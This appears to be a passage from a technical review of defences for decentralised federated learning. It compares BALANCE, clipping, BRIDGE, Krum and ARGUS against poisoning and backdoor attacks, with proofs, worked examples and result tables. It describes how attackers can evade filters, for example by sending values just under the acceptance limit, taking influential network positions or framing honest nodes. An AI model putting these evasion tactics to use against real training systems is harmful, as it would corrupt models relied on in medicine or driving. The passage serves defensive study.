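                            <----- clipping ----
```

BALANCE rejects the neighbour's value of 18, so the node stays at 10. Clipping reduces the 18 to 13, which moves the node to 11.5 if the neighbour's weight is one half. A plain average would move the node to 14. Sending 1,000 instead of 18 would not change the result of either defence.

If the neighbour is malicious, rejection is better in this case. But an attacker who knows the limit can send exactly 13, which BALANCE accepts in full. Rejection can also increase such an attacker's influence, because BALANCE divides the neighbours' half of the weight among only the accepted models. If only the attacker's model is accepted, it gets the entire half. Under clipping, the weights are fixed, so an attacker among four equally weighted neighbours never has more than a fifth of the weight.

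Clipping is more useful than rejection when an honest neighbour's model is far from one's own. He and colleagues tested a dumbbell-shaped network, in which a single link joins two tightly connected groups. One group had data for the digits 0 to 4 and the other for 5 to 9. Even without attackers, UBAR, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all stuck at about 50% accuracy, because the nodes at the link discarded what came from the other side. Clipping let the information through as well as plain averaging did. Fang and colleagues don't test BALANCE on a network like this.

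Experimental results differ on how well clipping resists attacks. He et al. found it the best method on two small networks, which had ten and nine honest nodes and two attackers each. In Fang et al.'s MNIST tests, clipping had an error of 91% under the Trim, adaptive and dissensus attacks. The dissensus attack, which He et al. designed, pushes each node away from its honest neighbours. Under that attack, BALANCE's error was 10% and UBAR's was 23%.

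The two groups may have tested different methods. Fang and colleagues describe clipping as a cap on the size of each received model, whereas He and colleagues cap its distance from the receiver's own model. A sign-reversed model has an ordinary size, so the first kind of cap would not change it. He and colleagues also have each node average its gradients over several rounds, which makes honest models less noisy.

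Choosing τᵢ is also difficult. The formula in the proof requires knowing which neighbours are honest, so He and colleagues use a practical substitute based on the distances to the closest neighbours.

Clipping, like BALANCE, does not remove all the damage attackers cause. Ye and Ling (2024) analysed clipping, trimmed means and other aggregation rules in *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks*. They concluded that attackers prevent the generalisation error, which is the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on new data, from vanishing even with unlimited training data.

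### Why the local share of attackers matters

He et al. argue that the harm to node i depends on its local share of malicious nodes, which is the total weight Wᵢⱼ that it gives to malicious neighbours, and not on their share of the whole network. One attacker linked to every node can do more harm than many attackers with few links.

Fang and colleagues' results support this. They built three random 20-node networks, each with 4 malicious nodes. The share of links joining a malicious node to an honest one was 16%, 22% or 32%. As that share increased, the trimmed mean's error under the Trim attack rose from 39% to 55% and then 87%, while BALANCE's error stayed at 10% to 11%.

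Some defences require each node to have more neighbours as the expected number of attackers grows. In *BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019), the designer chooses b, the largest number of malicious nodes expected in the network. Each node computes a trimmed mean by dropping the b highest and b lowest of its neighbours' values and averaging the rest with its own. It therefore needs more than 2b neighbours to learn anything from them, which means at least 9 when b is 4 and at least 401 when b is 200.

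Yang and Bajwa's proof also requires the network to have spare links. If we remove the malicious nodes and then up to b of each honest node's remaining incoming links, some set of at least b + 1 nodes must still be able to reach all the others. There is no known efficient way to check this, but their group found that random networks often satisfy it when every node has more than 2b neighbours. Given such a network, IID data and a strongly convex loss, all honest nodes converge on the best model as the amount of data grows.

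Now suppose that 4 of 20 nodes are malicious, but three of them are among the five neighbours of one honest node. Attackers make up 20% of the network but 60% of this node's neighbours. If the node gives itself and each neighbour equal weight, its local share is 50%, because three of the six models are malicious. The node holds 10, its honest neighbours send 9 and 11, and the attackers all send the same number. The average of the honest values is 10. The table shows where the node ends up, with equal weights for clipping and for the plain average:

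| Method | Attackers send 41 | Attackers send 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25.5 | 11.25 |
| Median, including own value | 26 | 11.75 |
| BRIDGE with b = 2 | 25.5 | 11.25 |
| Self-centred clipping, limit 3 | 11.5 | 11.25 |
| BALANCE, start of training (limit 3) | 10 | 10.75 |
| BALANCE, end of training (limit 1.1) | 10 | 10 |

With five neighbours, b can be at most 2, which is too low for three attackers, so BRIDGE does no better than the plain average. BALANCE does best because its reference is the node's own model, which doesn't depend on how many neighbours are malicious in that round. However, attackers who send 11.1 at the end of training still pass the check and move the node to 10.33, and they can repeat this every round.

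Such neighbourhoods occur by chance. In a network of 1,000 nodes with five random neighbours each and 20% of nodes malicious, about 46 of the 800 honest nodes would have mostly malicious neighbours. With ten neighbours each, the number falls to about five.

### Attackers in well-chosen positions

The hub network in which Bhattacharya and colleagues saw Krum and the geometric median collapse is scale-free. They also tested a small-world network, a ring of local links with some replaced by long-range ones. Each node in both networks had 250 MNIST images.

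With attackers in random positions, the layouts performed almost identically, and Krum's accuracy fell to 12% when 60% of nodes were malicious. In the scale-free network, corrupting the best-connected 5% of nodes did no damage, and corrupting 15% reduced accuracy only to 89%. Accuracy collapsed at 25% because about half of a typical honest node's neighbours were then malicious. This follows from a standard approximation for large scale-free networks, in which the best-connected quarter of nodes holds about half of all link ends.

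In the small-world network, the attackers occupied one end of each long-range link. When this made 27% of nodes malicious, accuracy was 78% with Krum and 80% with the geometric median, although the paper elsewhere says that it exceeded 90%. When 50% of nodes were malicious, accuracy ended at or below 50%.

He and colleagues use the dumbbell network to prove that poor connections can defeat any defence. Suppose every node in group A holds the value 0, and A has one link to group B and one to an attacker. The attacker imitates a whole group whose values are the opposite of B's. Group A then receives 0s from one link and 1s from the other, and its nodes have no way to identify the real group, however large the network is.

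Their guarantee for clipping therefore depends on the spectral gap, which measures how well the honest nodes are connected, from 0 (split into separate parts) to 1 (all linked to one another). They suggest that a gap of 0.35 is enough to withstand a local share of 10%. But by the constants in their proof, the local share has to be below the squared gap divided by 32, which is only 0.4% for a gap of 0.35. Clipping worked against far more attackers in their experiments, so the proof is probably too pessimistic.

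In 2026, Gabrielli and Tolomei tested how attackers' positions in the network affect BALANCE. They reused two of Fang and colleagues' networks, each with 4 malicious nodes out of 20, and planted a backdoor without enlarging the models. Moving the attackers to more influential positions raised the average attack success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% in the random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% in the ring. In some runs, the backdoor succeeded more often against BALANCE than against plain averaging.

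However, their settings were much looser than the original ones. They used γ = 1.5 and κ = 0.5, so the limit fell from 150% of the size of the node's own model to 91%, and they gave neighbours 75% of the weight instead of 50%. For the first four-fifths of training, a node would have accepted even a model with every parameter set to zero. The experiment shows how much position matters under a loose limit, but not how BALANCE would perform with its original settings. The attackers also knew the whole network, which never changed. They would not have this advantage among moving vehicles.

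Even without such attackers, BALANCE leaves nodes with different models, because each node accepts a different set. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) compares it with DFL-C, in which all nodes agree on a common set of models and merge that set. This agreement also protects against an attacker who sends different models to different neighbours. DFL-C's accuracy was competitive with BALANCE's, and all its nodes ended with the same model. In these tests, each BALANCE node received models from five neighbours, at most one of them malicious, so the comparison doesn't cover nodes whose neighbours are mostly malicious.

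## Why local checks struggle when nodes hold different data

A node running UBAR or BALANCE uses its own data or model to judge a neighbour's model. This works best when the two nodes have learned similar things. But a node has most to gain from neighbours whose data differ from its own, and their models are the hardest for it to judge. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that better design cannot remove this problem, because a node that could recognise every harmful model would already know enough to train a good one alone.

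### A vehicle that has never seen a stop sign

Suppose vehicles are learning to recognise ten kinds of road sign, and one vehicle's data contain eight of them but no stop or yield signs. It accepts a received model only if the model is at least as accurate as its own on local test images. An honest neighbour that has seen all ten kinds sends its model. An attacker sends one that is perfect on the eight familiar signs but classifies every stop and yield sign as a speed limit. If all ten signs are equally common, the results are:

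| Model | Eight familiar signs | Two missing signs | All ten signs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own | 96% | 0% | 77% | |
| Honest neighbour's | 94% | 90% | 93% | rejected |
| Attacker's | 100% | 0% | 80% | accepted |

The vehicle can measure accuracy only on familiar signs. If it tolerates a drop of two percentage points, it accepts both the honest model and the attacker's. In general, a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more honest models. Here, any threshold that accepts the honest model also accepts the attacker's, because the attacker's model scores higher.

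A distance check can make the same mistakes. The honest neighbour's model has learned two more signs, so its parameters have moved away from the vehicle's. The attacker's model can stay closer if the attacker changes little except how it treats the missing signs. A check that combines distance and loss, like UBAR, could therefore also reject the honest model and accept the attacker's.

The vehicle's own model also misclassifies the signs missing from its training data, so merging the attacker's model doesn't make it worse at recognising them. The merge does harm because the vehicle fails to learn two signs it could have learned, and the attacker chooses what it mistakes them for.

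### Two kinds of filter

Raynal and Troncoso analyse filters that give each received update θ (a whole model or a change to one) a score R and accept it if R is below a threshold δ. Ideally, R would be the merged model's largest possible error on any input in D, the full range of inputs the task covers. No node has all of D, so designers use substitutes of two main kinds.

A distance-based filter, or parameter check, uses

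R(θ, D) = Δ(θ, θ*)

where θ* is a reference and Δ is a measure of distance. In self-centred clipping, the reference is the node's own model. In Krum, it depends on everyone's updates. RoFL, a server-based defence, limits the size of each update, so its reference is zero.

A behaviour-based filter uses

R(θ, D) = π(θ; D) − π(θ*; D)

where π measures performance, for example by loss or error rate. One such filter, RD-SVM, compares the received model's loss with that of the node's own model. Another, ERR, compares the error rate after merging all the updates with the error rate after leaving one out. The formula refers to all of D, but a node has only its own sample S, so in practice it calculates R(θ, S).

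Raynal and Troncoso then define two games. In the first, a node receives an update and must tell whether it is benign or malicious. In the second, the node must use only its own data to produce a model whose loss is within ε of that of a model trained on all of D. They define a node's learning potential as how much better it would do in the second game if it had every participant's data.

### What the proofs establish

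According to the theorem on distance, a node that always wins the first game with a distance-based filter can also win the second, for any ε. To always win the first game, the node needs a reference and a distance threshold such that every update within the threshold is benign and every update beyond it is malicious. Raynal and Troncoso argue that a node that knows enough to choose these could search for updates that pass the filter and build a good model from them, so it would have nothing to learn from others.

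Raynal and Troncoso's published proof is a sketch, and two of its steps are doubtful. First, they treat harmless updates as useful, but an update that leaves the model unchanged is harmless and doesn't help the node learn. Second, they ignore the computing time needed to search for a good model. Recognising a good model can be far easier than finding one, so a node with plenty of data but a slow processor could still benefit from its neighbours. Raynal and Troncoso do acknowledge possible gains in efficiency.

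Whether or not these steps hold, a model close to an honest one can still be harmful. The small shifts an attacker can repeat against BALANCE can add up to a distance of τ × δ over τ rounds, if the attacker's updates take full effect and honest training never offsets them.

The theorem on behaviour has a firmer core, which comes from standard learning theory. Suppose a node's data are good enough to judge any model, meaning that every model's loss on S is within ε of its loss on D. Let h be the model with the lowest loss on S, and h* the best model on D. Writing L for loss,

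L(h; D) ≤ L(h; S) + ε ≤ L(h*; S) + ε ≤ L(h*; D) + 2ε

The first and last steps follow from the assumption about the data, and the middle step holds because no model has a lower loss on S than h. The node can therefore get within 2ε of the best possible model by training only on its own data.

Conversely, if a node still has much to learn, some models must do well on its data and badly elsewhere. The model it trained alone is one example, and an attacker can send another. Raynal and Troncoso make the stronger claim that a node's ability to judge updates is proportional to its ability to learn alone. Their sketch supports a link between the two but doesn't derive a fixed ratio.

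Neither theorem estimates how much damage an imperfect filter allows. For that, Raynal and Troncoso rely on experiments.

### Experiments with distance

In the main experiment, 18 honest participants and two attackers trained digit classifiers on MNIST for 50 rounds. The attackers used the other participants' updates to design their own, which cancelled honest contributions and pushed every parameter towards zero. Raynal and Troncoso tested self-centred clipping in a fully connected network. They tested RoFL and Multi-Krum with a server. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best.

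With IID data, the honest participants learned, but their models still drifted towards the attackers' target. Raynal and Troncoso expect the attack to succeed eventually, though they ran the experiment for only 50 rounds. With non-IID data, nobody learned under any of the three defences, and the Multi-Krum model ended up close to the target. All the runs included attackers, so they don't show how much of the failure the defences themselves caused.

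They also varied the limit in self-centred clipping:

| Limit | Honest training without attackers | Models under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no improvement in 50 rounds | drifted very slowly towards the target |
| 1 | improved but didn't finish | drifted further but didn't reach the target |
| 5 | learned quickly | almost reached the target within 50 rounds |

Loosening the limit helped both honest participants and attackers. When each node set its limit from the spread of its neighbours' models, attackers nearly tripled the average limit by sending models that increased the spread.

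Two further tests used tasks where mistakes could injure people. In the first, ten participants, two of them malicious, split 614 patient records between them and trained a model to predict diabetes. Under attack, the models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, whichever of the three defences was used. The error rate still settled at 32%, matching the best result in the study that the test reproduced, because most of the test patients didn't have the disease. Raynal and Troncoso don't describe an attack-free run of the same set-up, so it's unclear how much of this the attack caused.

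In the second test, 11 vehicles, one of them malicious, learned to predict steering angles from photographs of the road. The typical error (root mean square) was about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original study. The final model always steered straight ahead with Multi-Krum and RoFL, and the vehicles' models turned much too little with clipping. However, training lasted 300 rounds instead of the original 3,000, which may explain part of the larger error.

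### Experiments with behaviour

Raynal and Troncoso tested behaviour-based filters by training ten honest participants on MNIST and examining one participant's decisions. They varied how many of the ten digits this participant had seen or, in a separate series, how much IID data it had. They counted an update as harmful if it failed the filter's test on the whole dataset.

Training on more images or more digits made the node better at telling harmful updates from useful ones, but left it less to learn from other nodes. With 10% of the training data, about 6,000 images, it accepted 31.5% of harmful updates using RD-SVM and 36.9% using ERR. When it had trained on only two digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful. Its filtering improved sharply once it had trained on eight digits.

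These error rates are high, but every participant was honest, so the "harmful" updates were just those that happened to fail the full test. Some probably failed narrowly, and accepting those would do little damage. Raynal and Troncoso argue that an attacker who designed updates to pass would get through more often, which is plausible but not measured in this experiment.

### Fewer neighbours, more influence

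A wrong decision about a neighbour's model does more harm in a sparse network, where each model has more weight. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) is mainly about privacy, but some of its findings also concern robustness. If a node averages its own model equally with those of four neighbours, each neighbour's model has a fifth of the weight, whereas each participant's update in a server-based system of 36 has one thirty-sixth. An attacker in a decentralised network can also send each neighbour a different model, while a participant in a server-based system sends only one update per round. The attacker could therefore tailor each model to the classes that the neighbour receiving it lacks.

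An honest node's update has less influence on nodes farther away. In Pasquini and colleagues' example of five nodes in a chain, an update from one end reaches the other with a weight of 1/54, while an update from the adjacent node has a weight of 1/2. If the only vehicle that has seen stop signs is four links away, what it learned will have little effect on the receiving model, and any node in between may reject the model that carries it.

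Pasquini and colleagues also tested an attack that keeps a node from learning from others. The attacker sends back the node's own contribution, so the node gives too much weight to its own data. In a network of 36 nodes training on CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test performance was on average about ten times larger for the victim than for other nodes. The data were IID, so the attack doesn't depend on missing classes, although it can do more harm to a node that lacks some classes.

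As with UBAR, a returned model is likely to pass a local check. Self-centred clipping tended to make the attack worse, so that a victim's model leaked more about its training data, because clipping reduces what a node takes from dissimilar neighbours.

### Why some damage is unavoidable

Suppose a node receives five one-parameter models with the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and knows that exactly one sender is malicious. The honest average is 0 if the attacker sent the 1, and 0.25 if the attacker sent one of the zeros. The node receives the same five values in both cases, so any estimate it makes of the honest average will be off by at least 0.125 in one of them. The 1 would be an obvious outlier if honest nodes had similar data, but with non-IID data it could come from an honest node that is the only one with stop signs in its training data.

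*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) extends this kind of argument to training. Its proof constructs two learning problems that have different best models but look identical after robust aggregation, so no training method that relies on the aggregated result can solve both. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a similar lower bound on the error using two honest participants whose loss curves are lowest at different points. More computing time can't remove this error, because the information needed to tell the two problems apart is missing.

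Other theorems limit the damage from above. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, study networks in which each node moves its model part of the way towards its neighbours' models, using a robust rule. They prove that in one round, attackers can shift the average of the honest models by a squared distance of at most

2ρbη × V

Here V is the variance of the honest models, b is the largest total weight of malicious neighbours around any honest node, η is the step size, and ρ describes the quality of the rule. One practical rule they propose has ρ = 2. With ten honest nodes all linked to one another, one attacker linked to all of them, link weights of 1 and η = 0.1, the limit is 0.4V.

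If the honest models were identical, V would be zero and the attacker could not move them. Non-IID data keep V above zero because each round of local training makes the honest models diverge again, and the attacker's shifts can accumulate over many rounds. The guarantee also requires the honest nodes to be well connected relative to b. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no method can offer such a guarantee beyond a certain weight of malicious neighbours, which a fully connected network reaches when a third of its nodes are malicious.

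### When cooperation is still worth the risk

A node that refuses every model is safe from malicious neighbours, but it learns only from its own data. Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, compare this choice with cooperation under attack. They extend Ye and Ling's analysis of generalisation error to non-IID data. For cooperating nodes, the attackers add a term to the error bound that grows with

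σ² + δ²

where σ² is the noise from training on random samples and δ² measures how much the honest nodes' gradients differ because of their data. (This δ is unrelated to the filter threshold.) Collecting more data doesn't remove the term. A node that trains alone avoids it, but its own bound includes the difference between its data and the whole network's, which more local data of the same kind can't remove either.

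Cooperation helps a node most when it has few examples and they differ greatly from other nodes' examples. A node with plenty of data similar to everyone else's may do better alone. Ye and colleagues tested the first case on MNIST with ten nodes, two of them malicious, and a very uneven split of the digits (α = 0.01). The node that trained alone had a significantly larger generalisation error than the nodes that cooperated using a trimmed mean, clipping or another robust rule.

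This is good evidence that imperfect protection can be better than isolation, but Ye and colleagues' theorem compares only upper bounds on error, and the option with the smaller bound may not have the smaller error. The theorem covers strongly convex losses and rules such as the trimmed mean and clipping, but not filters that test behaviour. A small generalisation error also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can do equally badly on training data and new data.

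Fang and colleagues' tests of BALANCE provide more direct evidence. Errors stayed low under attack even when each node had examples of only three of the ten MNIST digits, so nodes learned the missing digits from their neighbours. This shows that an imperfect filter can work well, which is consistent with the theorems because they concern perfect filtering. However, the tests measured errors over all digits, which can hide a failure on one rare class.

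How much risk is acceptable depends on the application. Raynal and Troncoso suggest that the risk may be tolerable in advertising, but in the 2025 version of their paper they conclude that these defences are unsuitable for medicine and autonomous driving, where errors can cause physical harm.

Protection also reduces performance when nobody attacks. Yang et al. (2025), in *On the Tension Between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove lower bounds on how quickly training with robust rules converges when no participant is malicious, and find a tension between tolerating attackers and performing well without them. A system that is rarely attacked could therefore lose more performance to its defence than to attackers.

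### Merging only with similar nodes

A node can reduce the problem by merging only with nodes that have similar data, as DOTFL's vehicles try to do. Honest models then differ less, so the node can set a tighter limit and still wrongly reject fewer of them. Merging with similar neighbours is still useful if each has only a few examples.

But this approach loses much of the benefit of learning from neighbours with different data. If no vehicle in a group has stop signs in its training data, none can help the others learn to recognise them. An attacker can also pretend to have similar data, and in many decentralised systems it can choose which nodes to connect to. Pasquini and colleagues point out that nodes could instead connect only to neighbours they trust. Nodes could then learn from neighbours with different data, but they would need a reliable way to decide which ones to trust, and a trusted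 neighbour's software could still be compromised.

### Testing on shared data

The vehicle in the road-sign example could avoid both mistakes if it had a few pictures of the missing signs. On ten stop signs and ten yield signs, the honest model would classify about 18 correctly and the attacker's model would get none right. Twenty pictures are enough to tell these two models apart but far too few to train a good classifier. Raynal and Troncoso's argument has an important gap here, because a node can have enough data to judge a particular model and still have a lot to learn.

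The gap narrows if attackers know the test pictures. They can then train a model to recognise those 20 signs and misclassify others. To resist this, nodes must be able to use the test data to reliably evaluate any model an attacker might design. This is close to the condition in the proof and requires many more examples. Keeping the pictures secret or replacing them regularly would help, but a test set that every node can use is hard to keep secret from malicious nodes.

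Raynal and Troncoso also repeated their MNIST experiment with a server judging the updates on its own test data. The result was similar. The server judged well only when its data were representative and plentiful, and with such data it could have trained a good model itself. The same limitation applies whether the data are public or donated by participants, and donating data also reduces participants' privacy.

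Synthetic data may reduce that drawback. In Wang, Pan and Yao's *FedFG* (2026), each participant splits its network into a private feature extractor, which processes images, and a public classifier. It also trains a generator to produce artificial features for each class. Participants send their generators and classifiers to a server, which combines the generators, uses the result to create test features, and scores every classifier on them. The server then removes classifiers that are inaccurate or behave unusually, and gives more weight to the accurate ones.

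A shared generator could produce examples of classes missing from a node's data. Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier defences on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. But malicious participants send generators too, so they can influence the test data as well as the models being tested. If only a few honest participants have stop signs in their data, the quality of the artificial stop signs depends on those few. Their system also relies on a server. Without one, nodes would have to agree on a generator or rely on neighbours with examples of the missing classes to test the model.

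## Finding hidden triggers by asking other neighbours: ARGUS

A node can't expose a backdoor by testing a model on more clean images, because none of them contains the trigger. It also can't try every possible trigger, because even a 3 × 3 pixel square has 900 possible positions in a 32 × 32 colour image and about 10⁶⁵ possible colourings.

Biswas and colleagues designed ARGUS to work out the trigger from the model. A node searches each received model for a small pattern that makes the model assign images to one class. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours, which have received the same model, what they found. The node rejects the model if at least κ of them report a similar pattern.

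### Searching a model for a trigger

*FLIP* (2022) describes this kind of search, called trigger inversion, as looking for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign clean images to a chosen class. Neural Cleanse (2019) runs this search for every class and treats an exceptionally small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. ARGUS adapts a faster search from *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024), a defence for systems with a server.

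For each class y, the node does the following:

1. It takes a few of its own images, at most one per class. For each image x with correct class z, it calculates the gradient ∇ₓ[f(x)ᵧ − f(x)_z], where f(x)ᵧ is the model's score for class y. The gradient shows which pixel changes would push the image from z towards y.
2. It averages the gradients for each correct class and takes the strongest average as its first guess at the trigger.
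3. It adjusts this pattern in a few steps (five on CIFAR-10) to move more images into class y.
4. It measures the share of its images that the pattern moves.

The node keeps the most successful pattern for any class and flags the model if that pattern moves more than half of the images.

An unpoisoned model can also fail this test. If a sender's data are mostly photographs of horses, its model is biased towards "horse", and a small pattern may be enough to make it classify other images as horses. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse can find a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the pattern it found for the airplane class looked like an airplane.

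These false alarms make the search unusable by itself. When nodes rejected every flagged model on CIFAR-10, the backdoor almost disappeared, but they rejected 43.5% of all models with IID data and 82% at α = 0.25. At α = 0.25, clean accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than with a perfect defence. Checking with other neighbours cut the rejection rate from 82% to 14%, which is roughly the rate a perfect defence would have, because attackers sent about 14% of the models that honest nodes received.

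### Why real triggers match and false ones usually don't

When several nodes search a model that contains a real trigger, they tend to find similar patterns because they are all looking for the same trigger. If the model has no trigger, the patterns depend mainly on the few images each node used and are scattered over different pixels.

Two nodes rarely recover exactly the same pixels, even from a real trigger. ARGUS therefore keeps only the strongest 5% of pixels in each pattern (51 of 1,024 on CIFAR-10) and compares the two maps, a and b, by structural similarity, a standard measure in image processing. On CIFAR-10, it calculates the following for an 11 × 11 window around each pixel:

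(2μₐμᵦ + C₁)(2σₐᵦ + C₂) / [(μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁)(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)]

Here μₐ and μᵦ are the average strengths of the two maps within the window, σₐ² and σᵦ² are their variances, and σₐᵦ is their covariance. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the formula stable when the window is nearly empty. The similarity of the two patterns is the average over all windows, and identical patterns score 1.

Nodes can set the similarity threshold, ξ, before training. They generate 10,000 pairs of random patterns, smoothed so that adjacent pixels have similar values, as they do in the gradients of image classifiers. They set ξ to the similarity that only 1% of the pairs exceed. This requires the image size and the network design, but no training data or knowledge of the trigger. The threshold is 0.42 for CIFAR-10, 0.51 for FEMNIST and 0.15 for TinyImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 200 classes.

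On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, raising the threshold to 0.57 did little harm, but at 0.72 the attack success rate reached 47.7%. Lowering the threshold to 0.27 cut clean accuracy from 54.2% to 44.1%, because nodes rejected too many benign models.

False alarms behave much like random patterns on CIFAR-10, where ARGUS wrongly rejected only about 1% of honest models at α = 0.5. On FEMNIST, it wrongly rejected 27% to 40%, depending on the trigger, whereas if false patterns were random, a node asking two other neighbours would get a false match at most about 2% of the time. Biswas and colleagues point out that random patterns resemble each other more on FEMNIST's smaller images, but the higher threshold already allows for that.

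False patterns in handwriting may not be random, because several nodes could find the same natural feature, such as a stroke that turns one character into another. The rate may also include every model from honest neighbours that a node had permanently excluded. Clean accuracy on FEMNIST was still within one percentage point of a perfect defence, but losing a quarter of the honest models might reduce accuracy more on a harder task.

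### One decision, with κ = 1

Suppose node A receives a model from sender S and finds a pattern that changes the model's prediction to "horse" on seven of nine images. S has two other neighbours, an honest node B and a malicious node C. The threshold is 0.42, and κ = 1, so A needs one confirmation to reject the model.

| Sender S | Similarity of B's pattern to A's | C's reply | Confirmations | A's decision |
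|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.61 | "not suspicious", to protect S | 1 | reject |
| Honest, with many horse photographs | 0.20 | a random pattern, to frame S (similarity 0.17) | 0 | accept |

If A rejects the model, it averages its own model with those of its two remaining neighbours. With κ = 2, A would have accepted the malicious model, because C's denial left only one confirmation.

A higher κ makes it harder to frame honest nodes but easier to protect malicious ones. Suppose each sender has d neighbours, up to a of them malicious. To prevent the malicious neighbours from framing an honest sender on their own, κ must be at least a + 1. To catch a malicious sender despite their denials, κ can be at most d − a − 1, because the node that asks doesn't count as a confirmation. Both conditions hold only if

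d ≥ 2a + 2

so protection against one malicious neighbour requires four neighbours. In the main experiments, nodes had three neighbours and κ was 1, which means that a single attacker could confirm a false alarm if it sent a similar enough pattern. The attackers sent random patterns, which rarely match. An attacker could instead run the search itself and report what it found, which might work well on data like FEMNIST.

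### When too few honest neighbours can confirm

ARGUS assumes that every node has at least κ + 1 honest neighbours. It also assumes that nodes know the network two steps out, so that they can contact the sender's other neighbours.

Biswas and colleagues tested what happens when the first assumption fails. In a network of 16 nodes, four of them malicious, one honest node was the only honest neighbour of an attacker. No other honest node could confirm its assessment of the attacker's model, and the attack success rate on its own model reached 15.8%, compared with an average of 5.4% for honest nodes. They also arranged 16 nodes in a ring with two attackers side by side. The two honest nodes next to the attackers reached 48.5%, but the damage stayed local, as in the first test, and the other honest nodes averaged 5.7%.

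Having many attackers caused a different problem. In a fully connected network of eight nodes, half of them malicious, κ was set to 3, so a node could reject a malicious model only if all three other honest nodes found a matching pattern. ARGUS rejected only 16.4% of malicious models, and the attack success rate reached 26%. With κ = 1 and three neighbours per node, the attack success rate stayed at or below 6.5% as the number of attackers among 16 nodes rose from one to five.

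### From rejection to permanent exclusion

Rejecting most malicious models isn't enough to stop a backdoor. In a test with one attacker among 16 nodes, attack success averaged 55% when honest nodes rejected half of the attacker's models, and 34% when they rejected three quarters. When the attacker stopped after 100 rounds, attack success fell by only 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds.

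Each node therefore keeps a trust state for every neighbour. After two confirmed rejections in a row, a neighbour goes from trusted to suspected, and the node then rejects all of that neighbour's models. If there is another confirmed rejection in the next three rounds, the node permanently ejects the neighbour. Otherwise, it trusts the neighbour again. An honest node can also be ejected if its model has picked up the backdoor. This is deliberate, because such a node would continue to spread the backdoor.

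If a node wrongly rejects an honest neighbour's model with probability p in each round, independently of other rounds, the chance that a sequence leading to ejection starts in any given round is

π = p²[1 − (1 − p)³]

The first factor is the chance of two rejections in a row, and the second is the chance of at least one more in the next three rounds. With p = 1.1%, as measured on CIFAR-10, the risk of ejecting a given honest neighbour within 50 rounds is at most 0.02%. False alarms tend to come in clusters, and allowing for this raises the upper bound to 0.62%.

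The same calculation underestimates how long it takes to eject attackers. It uses a detection rate of 80% per round, which would lead to ejection after about four rounds on average, but that rate counts every model rejected after ejection as a detection. The group also reports 643 round-to-round transitions before ejection, across three runs with two attackers that had three neighbours each. That is about 36 rounds per link, nearly a quarter of the 160-round training. Early in training the backdoor is still weak, so the patterns that nodes recover match less well.

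### Results against other defences

In the main test, two of the 16 nodes were malicious, and each node had three neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was a 3 × 3 square, and the attackers poisoned 30% of their training images. They didn't merge the models they received, because merging would have weakened the backdoor. The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, averaged over honest nodes and three runs. The perfect defence is given the attackers' identities.

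| Defence | CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.25 | FEMNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect defence | 54.7% / 0.1% | 48.4% / 0.1% | 73.5% / 0.0% | 48.2% / 0.0% |
| None | 43.2% / 72.4% | 35.3% / 78.0% | 69.4% / 99.8% | 28.3% / 46.9% |
| BadFL | 37.4% / 45.7% | 30.4% / 50.4% | 69.2% / 99.8% | 27.1% / 45.6% |
| Two-limit clipping | 38.4% / 24.9% | 31.0% / 29.3% | 68.0% / 57.7% | 20.0% / 9.4% |
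| Multi-Krum | 47.4% / 15.1% | 41.5% / 17.8% | 73.2% / 0.0% | 37.3% / 0.0% |
| ARGUS | 53.3% / 1.7% | 45.6% / 6.9% | 72.8% / 0.0% | 43.3% / 0.0% |

ARGUS had the best combination of accuracy and protection on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but Multi-Krum was slightly better on FEMNIST. Multi-Krum also did well on CIFAR-10 with IID data, where both methods reached 65.0% accuracy and Multi-Krum limited attack success to 0.1%, compared with 1.6% for ARGUS.

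The attackers in these tests did not merge other models into their own, so their models moved away from the rest and became easier for Multi-Krum's distance check to detect. In every round, however, Multi-Krum rejected one of the three models that each node received. At least eight of the 14 honest nodes had no malicious neighbour, so they always discarded an honest model. This probably explains much of Multi-Krum's lower accuracy on non-IID data.

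After local training, each BadFL node corrects its own model using an estimate of the loss's curvature, without evaluating its neighbours' models. BadFL's designers tested it only against an untargeted attack, so its poor performance against backdoors isn't surprising.

*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) proposes the clipping defence. A node shortens any neighbour's update longer than 0.1, but allows its own update a length of up to 1. In tests on handwritten digits, with 60 nodes and 10% of them malicious, this reduced attack success to zero, and the models reached 96% accuracy. A single limit of 0.25 for all updates still let the attack succeed 40% of the time and reduced accuracy more.

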